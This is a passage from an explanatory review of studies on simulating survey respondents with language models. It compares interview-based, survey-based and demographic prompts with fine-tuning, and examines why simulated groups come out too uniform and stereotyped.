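| Name only | 2.69 | 14.4 | 74.1 | 85.9 |
| Wikipedia profile | 2.70 | 14.2 | 73.9 | 86.0 |
| 100 relevant answers | 3.02 | 11.2 | 79.3 | 87.7 |
| 1,000 answers by date | 2.94 | 9.5 | 71.9 | 89.3 |

Real interviews helped more than a biography, which barely improved on the person's name alone. Relevant interview answers gave the best match in content and personality, while a longer record reduced factual errors. But the model scored 85.9 percent on the factual test with only the name, because these people were in its training data or the answers were guessable. An unknown person's name would provide far less information, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the method would work for ordinary people.

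Contradictions were most common on questions about identity, such as a person's background or roles, where 16 to 23 percent of answers conflicted with the record. Fewer than 3.5 percent of answers about motives and values did. A vague statement about hard work is difficult to contradict, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that the simulations captured people's values better.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a separate adapter for each person on the small model Qwen3-8B. Compared with putting 100 past answers in the prompt, this raised the personality match from 74.8 to 77.8 percent, but also contradictions from 13.8 to 16.6 percent. They conclude that fine-tuning captures how someone talks but not what they know, although the fine-tuned models did better on the multiple-choice test. Each person answered different questions, so the results can't be used to check whether the simulations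 rank people correctly on the same question.

### Shopping records

Purchases and reviews record choices people made without a researcher asking. *The Persona Fidelity Gap* (2026) used the review histories of about 268,000 Amazon customers to build a map on which people with similar preferences are close together. It then placed simulated customers on the same map according to how they rated selected products. Some of these simulations were based on a real customer's history and others on a free-form description.

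Using real histories brought the simulated population about 30 times closer to the real one by one measure. The simulated customers also ranked products fairly well, with an accuracy of 0.72 to 0.85. But they covered only 4.6 to 9.4 percent of the real customers' range of preferences. Simulated customers in the same group had an average similarity of 0.94 to 0.99, where 1 means identical tastes, compared with 0.56 to 0.68 for matched real customers.

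Ranking accuracy can be high despite this variance compression if most people agree on which products are good. A shop could use such simulations to find a product that most customers will like, but they would be a poor guide to whether a product that most people dislike has a small group of devoted buyers.

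## Which method comes closest when all face the same test?

Most scores so far come from different people, questions and models, so they are a poor basis for ranking the methods. Two studies compared methods directly. Park and colleagues had models answer as the same 1,052 people, with and without fine-tuning, using descriptions that ranged from five demographic attributes to a two-hour interview. Better information about each person improved accuracy about twice as much as fine-tuning did. Williams and colleagues compared persona prompts with fine-tuned versions of the same small model on 193 survey questions. Fine-tuning matched groups' answers slightly better, but neither method reproduced the correlations between opinions.

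### Five descriptions of each person

Park and colleagues used a shortened script from the American Voices Project, which interviews a cross-section of Americans about their lives. They chose a script by other researchers to avoid tailoring the questions to their own tests. The script has 99 questions, starting with the participant's life story and moving on to family, work, health, money, religion, politics and experiences with the police.

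Each question had a time limit. After each reply, a language model used its notes on the participant and the latest part of the conversation to generate a follow-up question or move on. If someone mentioned enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire, the follow-up could be about a favorite trail. Interviews averaged 82 follow-up questions. In a pilot study, simulations based on these transcripts predicted survey answers as accurately as simulations based on interviews conducted by people.

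The participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. They repeated everything except the interview two weeks later. Claude Opus 5.5 answered as each participant from five different descriptions:

- age, gender, race, party and ideology
- a short paragraph the participant had written
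- the participant's answers to the personality test and the other survey questions
- the interview
- the interview and the survey answers together

Park and colleagues dropped 27 survey questions that closely matched an interview question, leaving 150. Keeping the 27 would have raised the interview simulation's accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

The researchers preregistered the comparison of interviews with demographics and self-descriptions, but added the survey files, the fine-tuned models and the measures of distortion later. Three of them founded a company that develops simulations of people, after the data collection and first analyses but before the current version of the study.

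### Accuracy on the General Social Survey

The table shows how often each method matched a participant's exact answer. The third column divides this rate by test-retest agreement. The last column shows how much each method closes the gap between the most common answer's match rate and test-retest agreement.

| Method | Exact matches (%) | Share of test-retest agreement (%) | Share of gap closed (%) |
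|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3 | 75 | 0 |
| Opus 5.5, self-description | 59.7 | 75 | 2 |
| Opus 5.5, demographics | 60.4 | 76 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, demographics, fine-tuned | 62.2 | 78 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, interview and surveys, not fine-tuned | 69.0 | 87 | 48 |
| Opus 5.5, surveys | 69.3 | 87 | 50 |
| Opus 5.5, interview | 69.4 | 87 | 50 |
| Decision trees, demographics and surveys | 72.6 | 91 | 66 |
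| Opus 5.5, interview and surveys | 72.8 | 92 | 67 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, interview and surveys, fine-tuned | 75.2 | 95 | 79 |
| Participants two weeks later | 79.5 | 100 | 100 |

The third column again makes the weak methods look better than they are. The demographic simulation gets 76 percent there but has closed almost none of the gap. The 85 percent relative accuracy in the study's 2024 version came from GPT-4o, an older model that gets 82 percent with interviews on the current 150 questions.

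Counting exact matches could understate the accuracy of a simulation whose uncertainty is justified. Park and colleagues therefore also had the model estimate the probability of each answer for 200 participants. They compared the squared error of these estimates with the error from predicting the whole sample's response distribution for every participant. Demographics reduced the error by only 3 percent, while the interview and surveys together reduced it by 28 percent.

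### Information compared with training

Replacing demographics with the interview and surveys raised accuracy by 12.4 points for Opus 5.5, 12.1 points for GPT-4o and 13.0 points for the fine-tuned Qwen model. Fine-tuning Qwen on the full files raised its accuracy by 6.2 points, about half as much. Qwen was 3.8 points behind Opus 5.5 before training and 2.5 points ahead afterward, so an open-weight model can overtake a stronger closed one if researchers have correct answers to train it on.

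Fine-tuning helped little when the model had only demographics. The fine-tuned version reached 62.2 percent, and decision trees trained on the same five attributes reached 62.1 percent. Since two such different methods scored nearly the same, the attributes probably contain little more information about these answers.

The decision trees in the table and the fine-tuned Qwen model learned from about 840 other participants' answers to the same questions they were tested on. A researcher asking a new question wouldn't have those answers. Opus 5.5 matched the trees without them, which is the best argument for prompting in this study. To match Opus 5.5 when it had only the interview, the trees needed about 200 people's answers to each question. With 100 people's answers, they got 66.9 percent.

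The interviews also didn't improve the trees' predictions. Park and colleagues converted each transcript into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and trained trees on those lists. The trees were 61.6 percent accurate, no better than with the five attributes, while Opus 5.5 was 69.4 percent accurate with the same transcripts. A language model is a convenient alternative to standard statistics for survey answers, but with interviews it picked up useful information that the standard method missed.

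### What the interviews contributed

Interviews and surveys had almost the same overall accuracy, but they were useful for different questions. The next table shows the percentage of exact matches for each type of question.

| Type of question | Demographics | Surveys | Interview | Both | Participants two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political attitudes and votes | 62 | 69 | 67 | 71 | 78 |
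| Social and moral attitudes | 61 | 68 | 65 | 69 | 79 |
| Self-descriptions, such as health or class | 45 | 62 | 66 | 68 | 76 |
| Facts and behavior | 65 | 76 | 80 | 81 | 85 |

Interviews were better for facts and self-descriptions partly because participants had often mentioned the answer. Opus 5.5 read 200 of the transcripts and judged that participants had stated or implied 70 percent of the answers about facts and behavior, but only about 25 percent of the answers about political and social attitudes. Some inferences were nearly certain, such as that a participant who had been on disability for 17 years had no supervisor at work. Others, such as a view on the death penalty inferred from "I am very liberal or progressive", relied on what people with similar politics tend to think.

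Even on questions where the transcript neither stated nor implied the answer, the interview simulation was 5 points more accurate than the demographic one. It is unclear what in the transcripts helped. How the participants spoke probably didn't matter much, because replacing each transcript with a list of facts lowered overall accuracy only from 69.4 to 68.7 percent.

A full interview may not be necessary either. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80 percent of each transcript, accuracy was 67.1 percent, so about three-quarters of the gain over demographics remained. But the remaining fifth of the transcript came from all parts of a two-hour conversation. A 24-minute interview would have to skip topics or cover them briefly, so it might do worse.

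### Eight distortions

Park and colleagues also measured eight distortions that earlier studies had found. The table compares the demographic simulation with two methods that used the interview and surveys. "Removed" is the share of the demographic simulation's distortion that each of the other two methods eliminated.

| Measure | Demographics, prompted | Both files, prompted | Removed (%) | Both files, fine-tuned | Removed (%) | People |
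|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in average answers (standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 50 | 0.11 | 64 | 0 |
| Spread relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 57 | 0.90 | 67 | 1 |
| Earth mover's distance (steps on the scale) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 49 | 0.12 | 62 | 0 |
| Average correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 60 | 0.19 | 71 | 0.12 |
| Share of variance on one dimension | 0.43 | 0.24 | 64 | 0.21 | 77 | 0.14 |
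| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 60 | 0.32 | 76 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 46 | 1.0 | 100 | 1 |
| Excess of money-maximizing choices in games | 0.042 | 0.043 | −4 | 0.044 | −7 | 0.013 |

The median reduction was 53.5 percent for prompting and 69.3 percent for fine-tuning. These medians are a rough guide because several rows measure related things. For example, answers that all follow from a person's ideology will raise the values in the fourth, fifth and sixth rows together. For comparison, the decision trees' answers had 0.85 times the human spread, about the same as Opus 5.5's answers with both files.

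Fine-tuning on demographics alone barely widened the spread of answers, from 0.70 to 0.71 of the human spread, and removed only 11 percent of the error in the averages. But it removed about half of the excess correlation between answers. Training therefore improved the correlations even when the model knew little about each person, while making the answers as varied as people's required more information.

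### Exaggerated experiments

In one of the five experiments, participants read about a nursing home employee who switched patients' medications, by accident or on purpose. They then chose a task, and more people chose to assign blame if the switch was deliberate. The size of this effect was 0.41 for people, 0.81 for simulations with both files and 2.52 for demographic simulations, measured as Cohen's d (the difference between the two conditions divided by the spread of answers within them).

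| Experiment | People | Both files, prompted | Demographics, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame for deliberate and accidental harm | 0.41 | 0.81 | 2.52 |
| Expected feelings after a fair or unfair decision | 0.37 | 2.71 | 5.61 |
| Benefits of stepping into a friends' conflict | 0.90 | 5.18 | 7.38 |
| Willingness to harm a dehumanized stranger | 0.04 | −0.06 | 0.23 |
| Trust when one has more or less power | 0.33 | 1.62 | 32.37 |

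The simulations with both files ranked the effects well, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real effect sizes. But with only five experiments, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.99.

Researchers who use simulations to decide how many people to recruit may recruit too few if the simulated effect is exaggerated. In the power experiment, they would need 145 people in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the real effect, but if they relied on the simulated effect, they would calculate that 8 were enough.

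Cohen's d divides the difference between conditions by the spread of answers, so answers that vary too little inflate it. In the four experiments with a clear human effect, this accounted for 37 percent of the exaggeration by simulations with both files. The other 63 percent came from differences between conditions that were too large.

The fine-tuned model's effects were about the right size, but it had trained on other participants' answers to the same experiments. It also missed one effect, predicting that a fair procedure would make no difference to people's feelings. These results are therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning would produce realistic effects in a new experiment.

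The simulations with both files also produced differences between groups that people didn't show. Park and colleagues compared effects between men and women, liberals and conservatives, and four other pairs of groups, making 30 comparisons. People showed two clear differences, about as many as chance would produce. The simulations showed 12, of which 11 had no clear counterpart among people. If someone used the simulations to find out which groups respond more to a message, most of the differences they found would be false.

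### Economic games

The interviews and surveys didn't help predict how people would play the games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.24, but it did so by predicting the same choice for nearly everyone.

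The richer files seem to help or hurt depending on which correlation is used. Across the five games played by one person, the correlation between real and simulated choices fell from 0.56 to 0.45 when both files replaced demographics. That correlation mostly measures whether the model knows which games lead people to hand over more money. Across people within a game, the correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.11, compared with 0.44 when the participants played again. The files helped the model tell generous people from selfish ones slightly better, but far too little to be useful.

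The simulations' choices stayed close to those Opus 5.5 made when given no description of a person. In the trust game, one player can send money to another, who receives triple the amount and decides how much to return. In the public goods game, players contribute to a pot that is doubled and divided equally. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn the most in total if both cooperate, but each earns more by defecting. The table shows the average percentage of money sent or contributed and the percentage of players who cooperated.

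| Choice | No description | Demographics | Both files | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent in the trust game | 50 | 54 | 52 | 68 |
| Contributed to the public good | 50 | 56 | 56 | 74 |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 100 | 98 | 70 | 64 |

Richer files brought cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma close to the human rate and left the other two games almost unchanged. The last row of the distortion table does not show this improvement because it counts only errors toward the choice that earns the most money, and almost universal cooperation is an error in the opposite direction. When errors in both directions are counted, the interview and surveys reduced the demographic simulation's error in the games' averages by 42 percent.

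### Persona prompts against adapters trained on Reddit

Park and colleagues trained their model on survey answers. Williams and colleagues tested a cheaper kind of fine-tuning, using OpinionGPT's adapters for ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. Each adapter was trained on roughly 10,000 to 20,000 text samples from the group's Reddit forums. The persona prompts used the same underlying model, Phi-3-mini, so a better model doesn't explain the difference between the methods.

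For each group, the researchers asked each of 193 World Values Survey questions 500 times at a temperature of 0.9. They measured the distance between the generated answers and the group's real answers on a scale from 0 to 1, using earth mover's distance for questions with ordered options and total variation distance for the rest.

| Measure | Persona prompts | Adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from people's answers | 0.219 | 0.198 |
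| Average variance of answers | 0.075 | 0.109 |
| Questions with the same answer all 500 times, average per group | 10 | 2.5 |
| Unusable answers, range across groups (%) | 5–6 | 6–14 |
| Match with human correlations between questions | 0.625 | 0.594 |
| Match with human correlations between topics | 0.362 | 0.449 |

The adapters matched the response distributions better than persona prompts for eight of the ten groups, but the advantage was modest. The model's answers varied too little even with no persona. Persona prompts reduced the spread further, while the adapters increased it, often beyond the human level. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 increased the variance under persona prompts only from 0.068 to 0.078, so a different setting in this range would not have closed the gap between the methods.

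Some of the variety came from the order of the options rather than a range of opinions. With both methods, reversing the options shifted the average answer by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers used each order half the time to balance this out, but combining two equal halves whose averages differ by d adds d²/4 to the variance. A shift of 0.2 therefore adds 0.01, and the shift of 0.29 for the adapter trained on women's posts adds about 0.02.

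Neither method came close to reproducing the correlations between real people's opinions. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, two random halves of the real respondents matched at 0.999. The adapters gave more varied answers than the persona prompts, but they were better only at reproducing correlations between broad topics, such as religion and trust. The persona prompts were slightly better for correlations between single questions.

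Phi-3-mini has fewer than 4 billion parameters, so these results may be a poor guide to current large models. Park and colleagues compared correlation tables in a similar way, using individuals' answers to 72 questions. The match was 0.77 for Opus 5.5 with demographics and 0.93 with the interview and surveys. The two studies' scores aren't directly comparable, because Williams and colleagues correlated the averages of ten groups, but the higher figures suggest that better models and richer descriptions can recover much more of the structure than either method did with Phi-3-mini.

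### Why rich files helped in one study and barely in another

Park and colleagues found that richer information raised accuracy by 12.4 percentage points over demographics. In the digital-twin study by Peng and colleagues, 500 answers from each person raised it by only 0.2 points. The studies also disagree about whether simulations are closer to the people they represent or to the model's default answers. Peng and colleagues' twins were closer to the default answers. In Park and colleagues' study, the demographic simulation agreed with the default 75 percent of the time and with the person 61 percent of the time, while the simulation using the interview and surveys agreed with the default 64 percent of the time and with the person 73 percent of the time.

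Part of the difference comes from how the studies measured success. Peng and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, which narrows the gap in scores between a generic answer and a perfect one. But this can't explain most of it. If people would repeat their answers to the new studies about as accurately as they did in Twin-2K-500 (0.817), the full file closed only about 3 percent of the gap between the accuracy of predictions from demographics and people's own consistency. The equivalent figure for Park and colleagues is 65 percent.

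Correlations across people also differ. Peng and colleagues found an average of 0.20, while Park and colleagues report 0.64 for the simulation with both files and 0.76 for people answering again, both on survey questions with ordered answers. Park and colleagues' type of correlation estimates the link between the opinions behind the answer options. It tends to give higher values than an ordinary correlation, but hardly three times as high.

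Peng and colleagues' warning about correlations within a person applies to one of the main results. Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.83 between real and simulated personality scores for the interview simulation, but they calculated it across each person's five traits. Across people, the correlation was 0.56, compared with 0.86 when people retook the test.

The choice of language model explains little. Newer models didn't improve Peng and colleagues' twins, while Park and colleagues got almost the same benefit from rich files with GPT-4o, which is older than the GPT-4.1 used for the twins. The interview format isn't essential either, since Park and colleagues got nearly the same accuracy from survey answers alone as from interviews.

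The most convincing explanation is a difference in how closely the questions were related to the information in each person's file. In Park and colleagues' study, the survey file contained the person's other answers to the same survey. To predict someone's view of premarital sex, the model could use that person's answer about sex between teenagers. Opus 5.5 judged that 55 percent of the answers predicted from the surveys were already stated or implied in them, compared with 41 percent for the interviews. Peng and colleagues' files covered personality, reasoning and economic preferences, while their questions covered topics such as hiring algorithms, luxury goods and online privacy.

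Results from ordinary statistical models support this explanation. Park and colleagues' decision trees closed 66 percent of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching people's own consistency. Peng and colleagues' equivalent had a correlation below 0.29. In both studies, a language model with one kind of file did about as well as a statistical model trained on roughly 200 people. The language models in the two studies may have been similarly good at using their files, with one study's files containing more of what the researchers wanted to know.

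The economic games tested the same people, files and model on a different subject, and the benefit of the rich files almost disappeared. No transcript stated how a person would play, and Opus 5.5 found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5 percent of cases. People's choices in the games were also less consistent than their survey answers, but adjusting for this raised the interview simulation's correlation only from 0.11 to 0.19. Ahn and colleagues found a similar pattern in Twin-2K-500, where the twins captured individual differences much better on policies than on other subjects.

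Familiarity with the General Social Survey may also have helped, because decades of research describe how its answers relate to one another, and a model could have learned these patterns in training. By contrast, many of Peng and colleagues' materials were new. Testing interview-based simulations on the 19 new studies would help separate the effects of familiarity and format from that of relevance, but outsiders can't do this with the existing interviews, which Park and colleagues have kept private to protect participants.

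Before building digital twins from survey data, researchers can ask a few hundred people the target question and test whether an ordinary statistical model predicts their answers better from the survey data than from demographics. If it doesn't, putting all the survey data in a prompt is unlikely to help much. This check is less informative for interviews, because the decision trees gained almost nothing from transcripts that Opus 5.5 used well. For interviews, researchers need to run the simulation on a small sample and compare the results with those from a demographic prompt.

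## Why do simulated groups come out too uniform and too stereotyped?

Simulated members of a group tend to agree with one another too much, and the differences between simulated groups are often exaggerated. Researchers have proposed four causes: short descriptions leave out most of what shapes a person's answers, instruction tuning makes models favor one answer, training text often contains outsiders' views of a group, and models write unrepresentative personas. The evidence is strongest for instruction tuning. Missing information matters mainly when a model gives its single best guess, and model-written personas mostly shift the average answer in one direction.

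### How lost disagreement becomes a stereotype

When a population consists of several groups, the variance of its answers has two parts:

total variance = Σ_g w_g v_g + Σ_g w_g (m_g − m)².

Here w_g is group g's share of the population, v_g is the variance of answers within the group, m_g is the group's average answer and m is the overall average. The sum of the w_g v_g terms measures disagreement within groups, and the rest measures differences between groups.

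Suppose two groups are equally large, and 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B answer yes to a question. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, within each group and 0.1², or 0.01, between the groups. The table compares these people with two simulations. One samples answers at a temperature of 0.5, which squares each group's probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The other gives every persona its most likely answer.

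| Answers | Group A, yes (%) | Group B, yes (%) | Variance within groups | Variance between groups | Share between groups (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 40 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 4 |
| Drawn from squared probabilities | 69 | 31 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 15 |
| Most likely answer | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 100 |

If the model always gives each group's most likely answer, all disagreement within the groups disappears and the gap between them grows from 20 points to 100. But half the population still answers yes and the total variance is still 0.25, so comparing overall distributions would not reveal the error.

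The same rule can also erase a real difference between groups. If 70 percent of one group and 60 percent of another answer yes, every simulated member of both groups answers yes. Whether simulated groups come out as caricatures or as copies of each other therefore depends partly on whether the real groups' majorities disagree.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, calculated the between-group share of variance for real respondents and for four models that answered from demographic profiles. In one extreme case, political views explained about 1.5 percent of the variance in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent in the simulations. When the models gave single answers, their between-group share exceeded that of real respondents by a median of 3 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model and survey. The excess was larger for Llama's 70-billion-parameter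 model than for its 8-billion-parameter one on both surveys.

The between-group share of variance rises when members of a group agree too much, even if the gap between groups stays the same. If the variance is 24 within groups and 1 between them, cutting the 24 to 6 raises the share from 4 to 14 percent. A higher share therefore doesn't rule out flattening within groups, although Chen and colleagues present it as the opposite. Their direct comparison of gaps is better evidence of exaggeration. In that comparison, the models inflated differences between demographic segments two- to fourfold. In 50 to 72 percent of cases, the models also picked the wrong segment as the one most likely to hold a view.

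### Missing information

A model given only a short description can't predict how the people who fit it will differ. Ziaei estimates that even the best possible predictions from 60-word personas would have only about 0.31 of the standard deviation of human answers, or roughly a tenth of the variance. Demographic lists probably leave out even more, since Sorensen's value-based clusters of raters predicted judgments far better than the same number of demographic groups did.

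However, missing information doesn't have to make a simulation uniform. In the example, a model that draws yes with probability 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B reproduces all the variance, although it has no information about individuals. Cross-entropy, the −Σ p_k log q_k loss from the fine-tuning example, is minimized by matching the full spread of answers for each description. Ziaei argues that training on it leads a model to the average answer instead, but that is true of training that minimizes squared error. If the spread is missing, either the model's probabilities are too concentrated on a few answers or the researcher has used only the most likely answer.

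Missing information does not seem to be the main cause, because models given the same personas differed widely in spread. In Ziaei's tests, the ratio of simulated to human standard deviation ranged from 0.58 for GPT-4o to 0.87 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it was 1.22 for the Llama base model. After survey training, the Tulu model's ratio in Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya was below 0.31, the average ratio that the personas would justify, so its guesses apparently failed to reflect differences that the personas described. In Western countries its ratio was well above 0.31, which suggests that its guesses varied more than the personas justified. These comparisons are rough because 0.31 is an average.

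The distinction between missing information and stereotyping also affects how to interpret *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026). They gave seven models the demographic profiles of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents and counted how often a simulated person's answers were closer to the group's median answers than the real person's were. By chance, this would happen about half the time. The rate was 83 percent for Qwen2.5-72B and 81 percent for GPT-5.1, but only 28 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

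Zhong and colleagues interpret high rates as stereotyping. But if a model were given only a person's group, the group's median answers would be sensible guesses, and always giving them would score 100 percent. A low rate can simply reflect bad guesses, and Llama-3.1-8B also had the lowest correlation with people's real answers. Replacing the profile with a conversation that gradually revealed the same attributes lowered the rate for all seven models, to 32 percent for GPT-5.1. But GPT-5.1's correlation with real answers also fell, from 0.61 to between 0.54 and 0.57, so some of the apparent individuality was probably error.

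### Instruction tuning

Training on preferences raises the probability of answers that people, or a model trained to imitate them, rate highly. In the standard formulation, the tuned model's probability for answer y is

p_tuned(y) ∝ p_base(y) exp(r(y) / β),

where r(y) is the reward for the answer and β controls how close the tuned model stays to the base model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a "typicality bias" in these ratings, meaning that people prefer familiar text to unusual text. Suppose the reward is α log p_base(y), so that more typical answers earn more. The tuned probability is then proportional to p_base(y) raised to the power 1 + α/β. If α equals β, training squares the probabilities, and the 20-point gap in the example grows to 38 points without the model learning any new stereotype.

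Grief-Albert and colleagues measured something close to this on economic questions. Differences between groups were about 70 percent of their real size in three base models and about twice their real size in the tuned versions. The tuned models were also worse at reproducing which groups differ most. Their correlation with the real pattern was 0.35 to 0.59, compared with 0.61 to 0.75 for the base models, but these figures are based on only 15 pairs of groups. One explanation the researchers consider is that a tuned model answers as an assistant imagining a Republican, while a base model continues text as a Republican might. They can't tell from their data whether the cause is this or a simpler loss of variety.

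Jang and colleagues provide the best evidence that instruction tuning itself causes the loss. In their tests of sampling from stated probabilities, Qwen2.5's base model had an error of 0.20, again in total variation distance. The error was 0.17 after further training on trillions of tokens, mostly code, but 0.54 after instruction tuning. They also added varying amounts of the difference between the base and tuned weights to the base model. The error rose from 0.20 to 0.46 when they added the full difference, and to 0.52 when they added 1.25 times the difference. These tests used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and artificial targets, so the effect on opinions in larger models could differ in size.

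Typicality bias can't be the whole explanation, because variety also falls in models that were never trained on preferences. The tuned version of Mistral-7B was trained only on example answers, and its error was 0.45, compared with 0.20 for the base model. Ziaei found the same in the stages that turned Llama 3.1 70B into Tulu 3. The table shows the spread of each version's answers relative to the spread of people's answers, for five Western countries and seven others.

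| Version | Exact matches (%) | Spread, all countries | Spread, Western | Spread, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After training on example answers | 51.2 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After training on preferences | 49.7 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Half of the spread disappeared at the first stage, with almost no gain in accuracy, and the gap between Western and other countries opened at the same time. Training on one good answer per request may be enough to cause this. The models that Skobelev and colleagues trained on many people's answers to the same questions regained a realistic spread, so supervised training isn't harmful in itself.

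The base model's 1.22 isn't evidence that it captured individuals, though. Ziaei recorded only the most likely answers, so all of that spread came from differences between the personas. A perfect guesser's answers would have shown far less spread. The base model's average error was also larger than any Tulu version's.

On moral questions, tuned models may also default to the socially acceptable answer. One survey question is whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. GPT-4o's answers did not vary within any country. The Tulu model trained on survey data answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents, although the average among Kenyans was 3.44.

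### Repairing a tuned model

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, tried to make a base model as usable as a tuned one without reducing its variety. Each training example begins with a description of a task or person, followed by many inputs with their answers, in random order. The training loss is calculated only on the answers. Since several answers could plausibly come next, the model does best by spreading its probability over them, then updating those probabilities as it reads more examples. The data came from more than 40 sources, including surveys, ratings and random draws.

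The Spectrum Tuning paper tested three model families on seven datasets that were not in the training data, most of them human judgments. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the target distributions was 0.228 for instruction-tuned models, 0.083 for base models and 0.069 after Spectrum Tuning. Base models therefore already had most of the advantage over instruction-tuned models. The practical gain over base models was that models put more than 90 percent of their probability on valid answers after Spectrum Tuning, compared with about half before. Applying Spectrum Tuning to an instruction-tuned model instead of a base model also gave 0.069, so the damage from instruction tuning is largely reversible.

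The models trained this way were generally worse at ordinary tasks than instruction-tuned ones, and often failed to meet exact requirements such as "in five words". Sorensen and colleagues trained models no larger than 14 billion parameters. They also didn't test whether differences between demographic groups came out the right size, so a closer match to overall distributions may leave stereotypes in place.

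People who can't retrain a model can use verbalized sampling, in which the prompt asks for several answers with a probability for each, and software draws one. The probabilities may be less important than asking for several answers at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for many answers to simple questions. With 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 87 percent of the possible answers when it gave probabilities and 93 percent when it didn't, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama covered 94 percent with probabilities and 92 percent without. Jang and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o could reproduce stated distributions with an error of 0.03, either by listing many example answers or by giving probabilities. Eight ways of requesting one answer at a time all had errors of at least 0.43.

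These prompts improve the overall distribution of answers more reliably than they improve the differences between groups. When Chen and colleagues asked each persona for probabilities instead of one answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6's divergence from the General Social Survey fell from 0.082 to 0.017. But demographics already explained too much of the variation in the model's answers, and the median excess rose from 8 to 10 percentage points. For Llama-3.3-70B on the World Values Survey, the median excess fell from 14 to 5 points.

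### Text written by outsiders

Even a model with perfectly calibrated probabilities could have learned an inaccurate view of a group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) point out in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* that online text rarely states its author's demographics. When a phrase such as "a person with impaired vision" appears, someone outside the group may well have written it. A model prompted with that phrase might therefore give an outsider's idea of the group, which they call misportrayal. They also argue that models flatten groups because training rewards likely text, which discourages less common views.

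The researchers tested this with 3,200 Americans and 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Members of each group answered open questions as themselves, and people outside the group answered as they imagined a member would. Four models, including GPT-4, also answered as if they were members. They collected 100 responses from each source and used six measures, such as shared words and similarity of meaning, to compare the models' answers with both sets of human answers.

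When asked what life is like for someone with a given identity, the models gave answers significantly closer to those of outsiders in 23 of 24 combinations of model and measure for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, the figures were 15, 27 and 32 out of 48. In one answer about immigration, a simulated person with impaired vision mentioned being unable to see the border. There was no such pattern when the task was to rate or rephrase a text. The six measures use the same responses, so these counts overstate the amount of independent evidence, but the result for some identities is hard to dismiss.

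The high figure for White people fits the explanation, since White Americans seldom mention their own race. The effect of using names also supports the explanation. Replacing "Black man" or "Black woman" with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually moved the answers closer to those of group members, presumably because names often appear next to text written by people with those names. White names helped less, and names can't help with impaired vision because no name indicates it.

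*Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar contrast. People from different social groups had broadly overlapping associations with unfamiliar images. The model's own associations were also similar across groups and varied too little, but the stereotypes it constructed for each group differed sharply.

Wang and colleagues also found that the models' answers varied less than people's on nearly every measure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of five answer categories. When GPT-4's temperature was raised to 1.4, it produced nonsense, and the range of meanings in its answers was still narrower than people's.

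This is good evidence of flattening, but it only weakly supports their explanation. All four models had been tuned on example replies to instructions, including the one chosen because its training left out moralizing answers. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that base models gave much more varied answers than tuned models, even though base models are trained only to predict likely text. Instruction tuning is therefore a better explanation for the lack of variety, while text written by outsiders may explain the particular ways the answers are wrong.

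Training a model on group members' own writing tests more directly whether the main problem is text written by outsiders. The Reddit adapters that Williams and colleagues studied widened the range of answers but matched real groups only slightly better than persona prompts did. That counts against this explanation, although Reddit users are a poor sample of most groups.

### Personas written by a model

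Census tables provide age, sex, race and state, but not hobbies or political beliefs, so researchers often have a model fill in the rest. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested how this affects simulated opinions. They started with census attributes and added progressively more model-written content, first objective details such as income, then subjective ones such as ideology, and finally free-form biographies. Six open-weight models produced about a million personas.

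Simulated votes in the 2016, 2020 and 2024 American elections moved further left when a model had written more of each persona. With Llama 3.1 70B, personas based only on census data came closest to the 2024 result, while with free-form biographies every state voted Democratic. The pattern persisted when one model wrote the personas and another answered as them, so at least part of the skew came from the persona text.

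The skew extended beyond politics. Personas with more model-written detail more often chose a greener car that cost $10,000 more, the liberal arts over science and engineering, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to these questions, so they could show that the personas' answers shifted but not how far they were from real people's. A likely reason for the shift is that the biographies became more positive as they grew longer, with many words such as "proud" and "community" and little about hardship.

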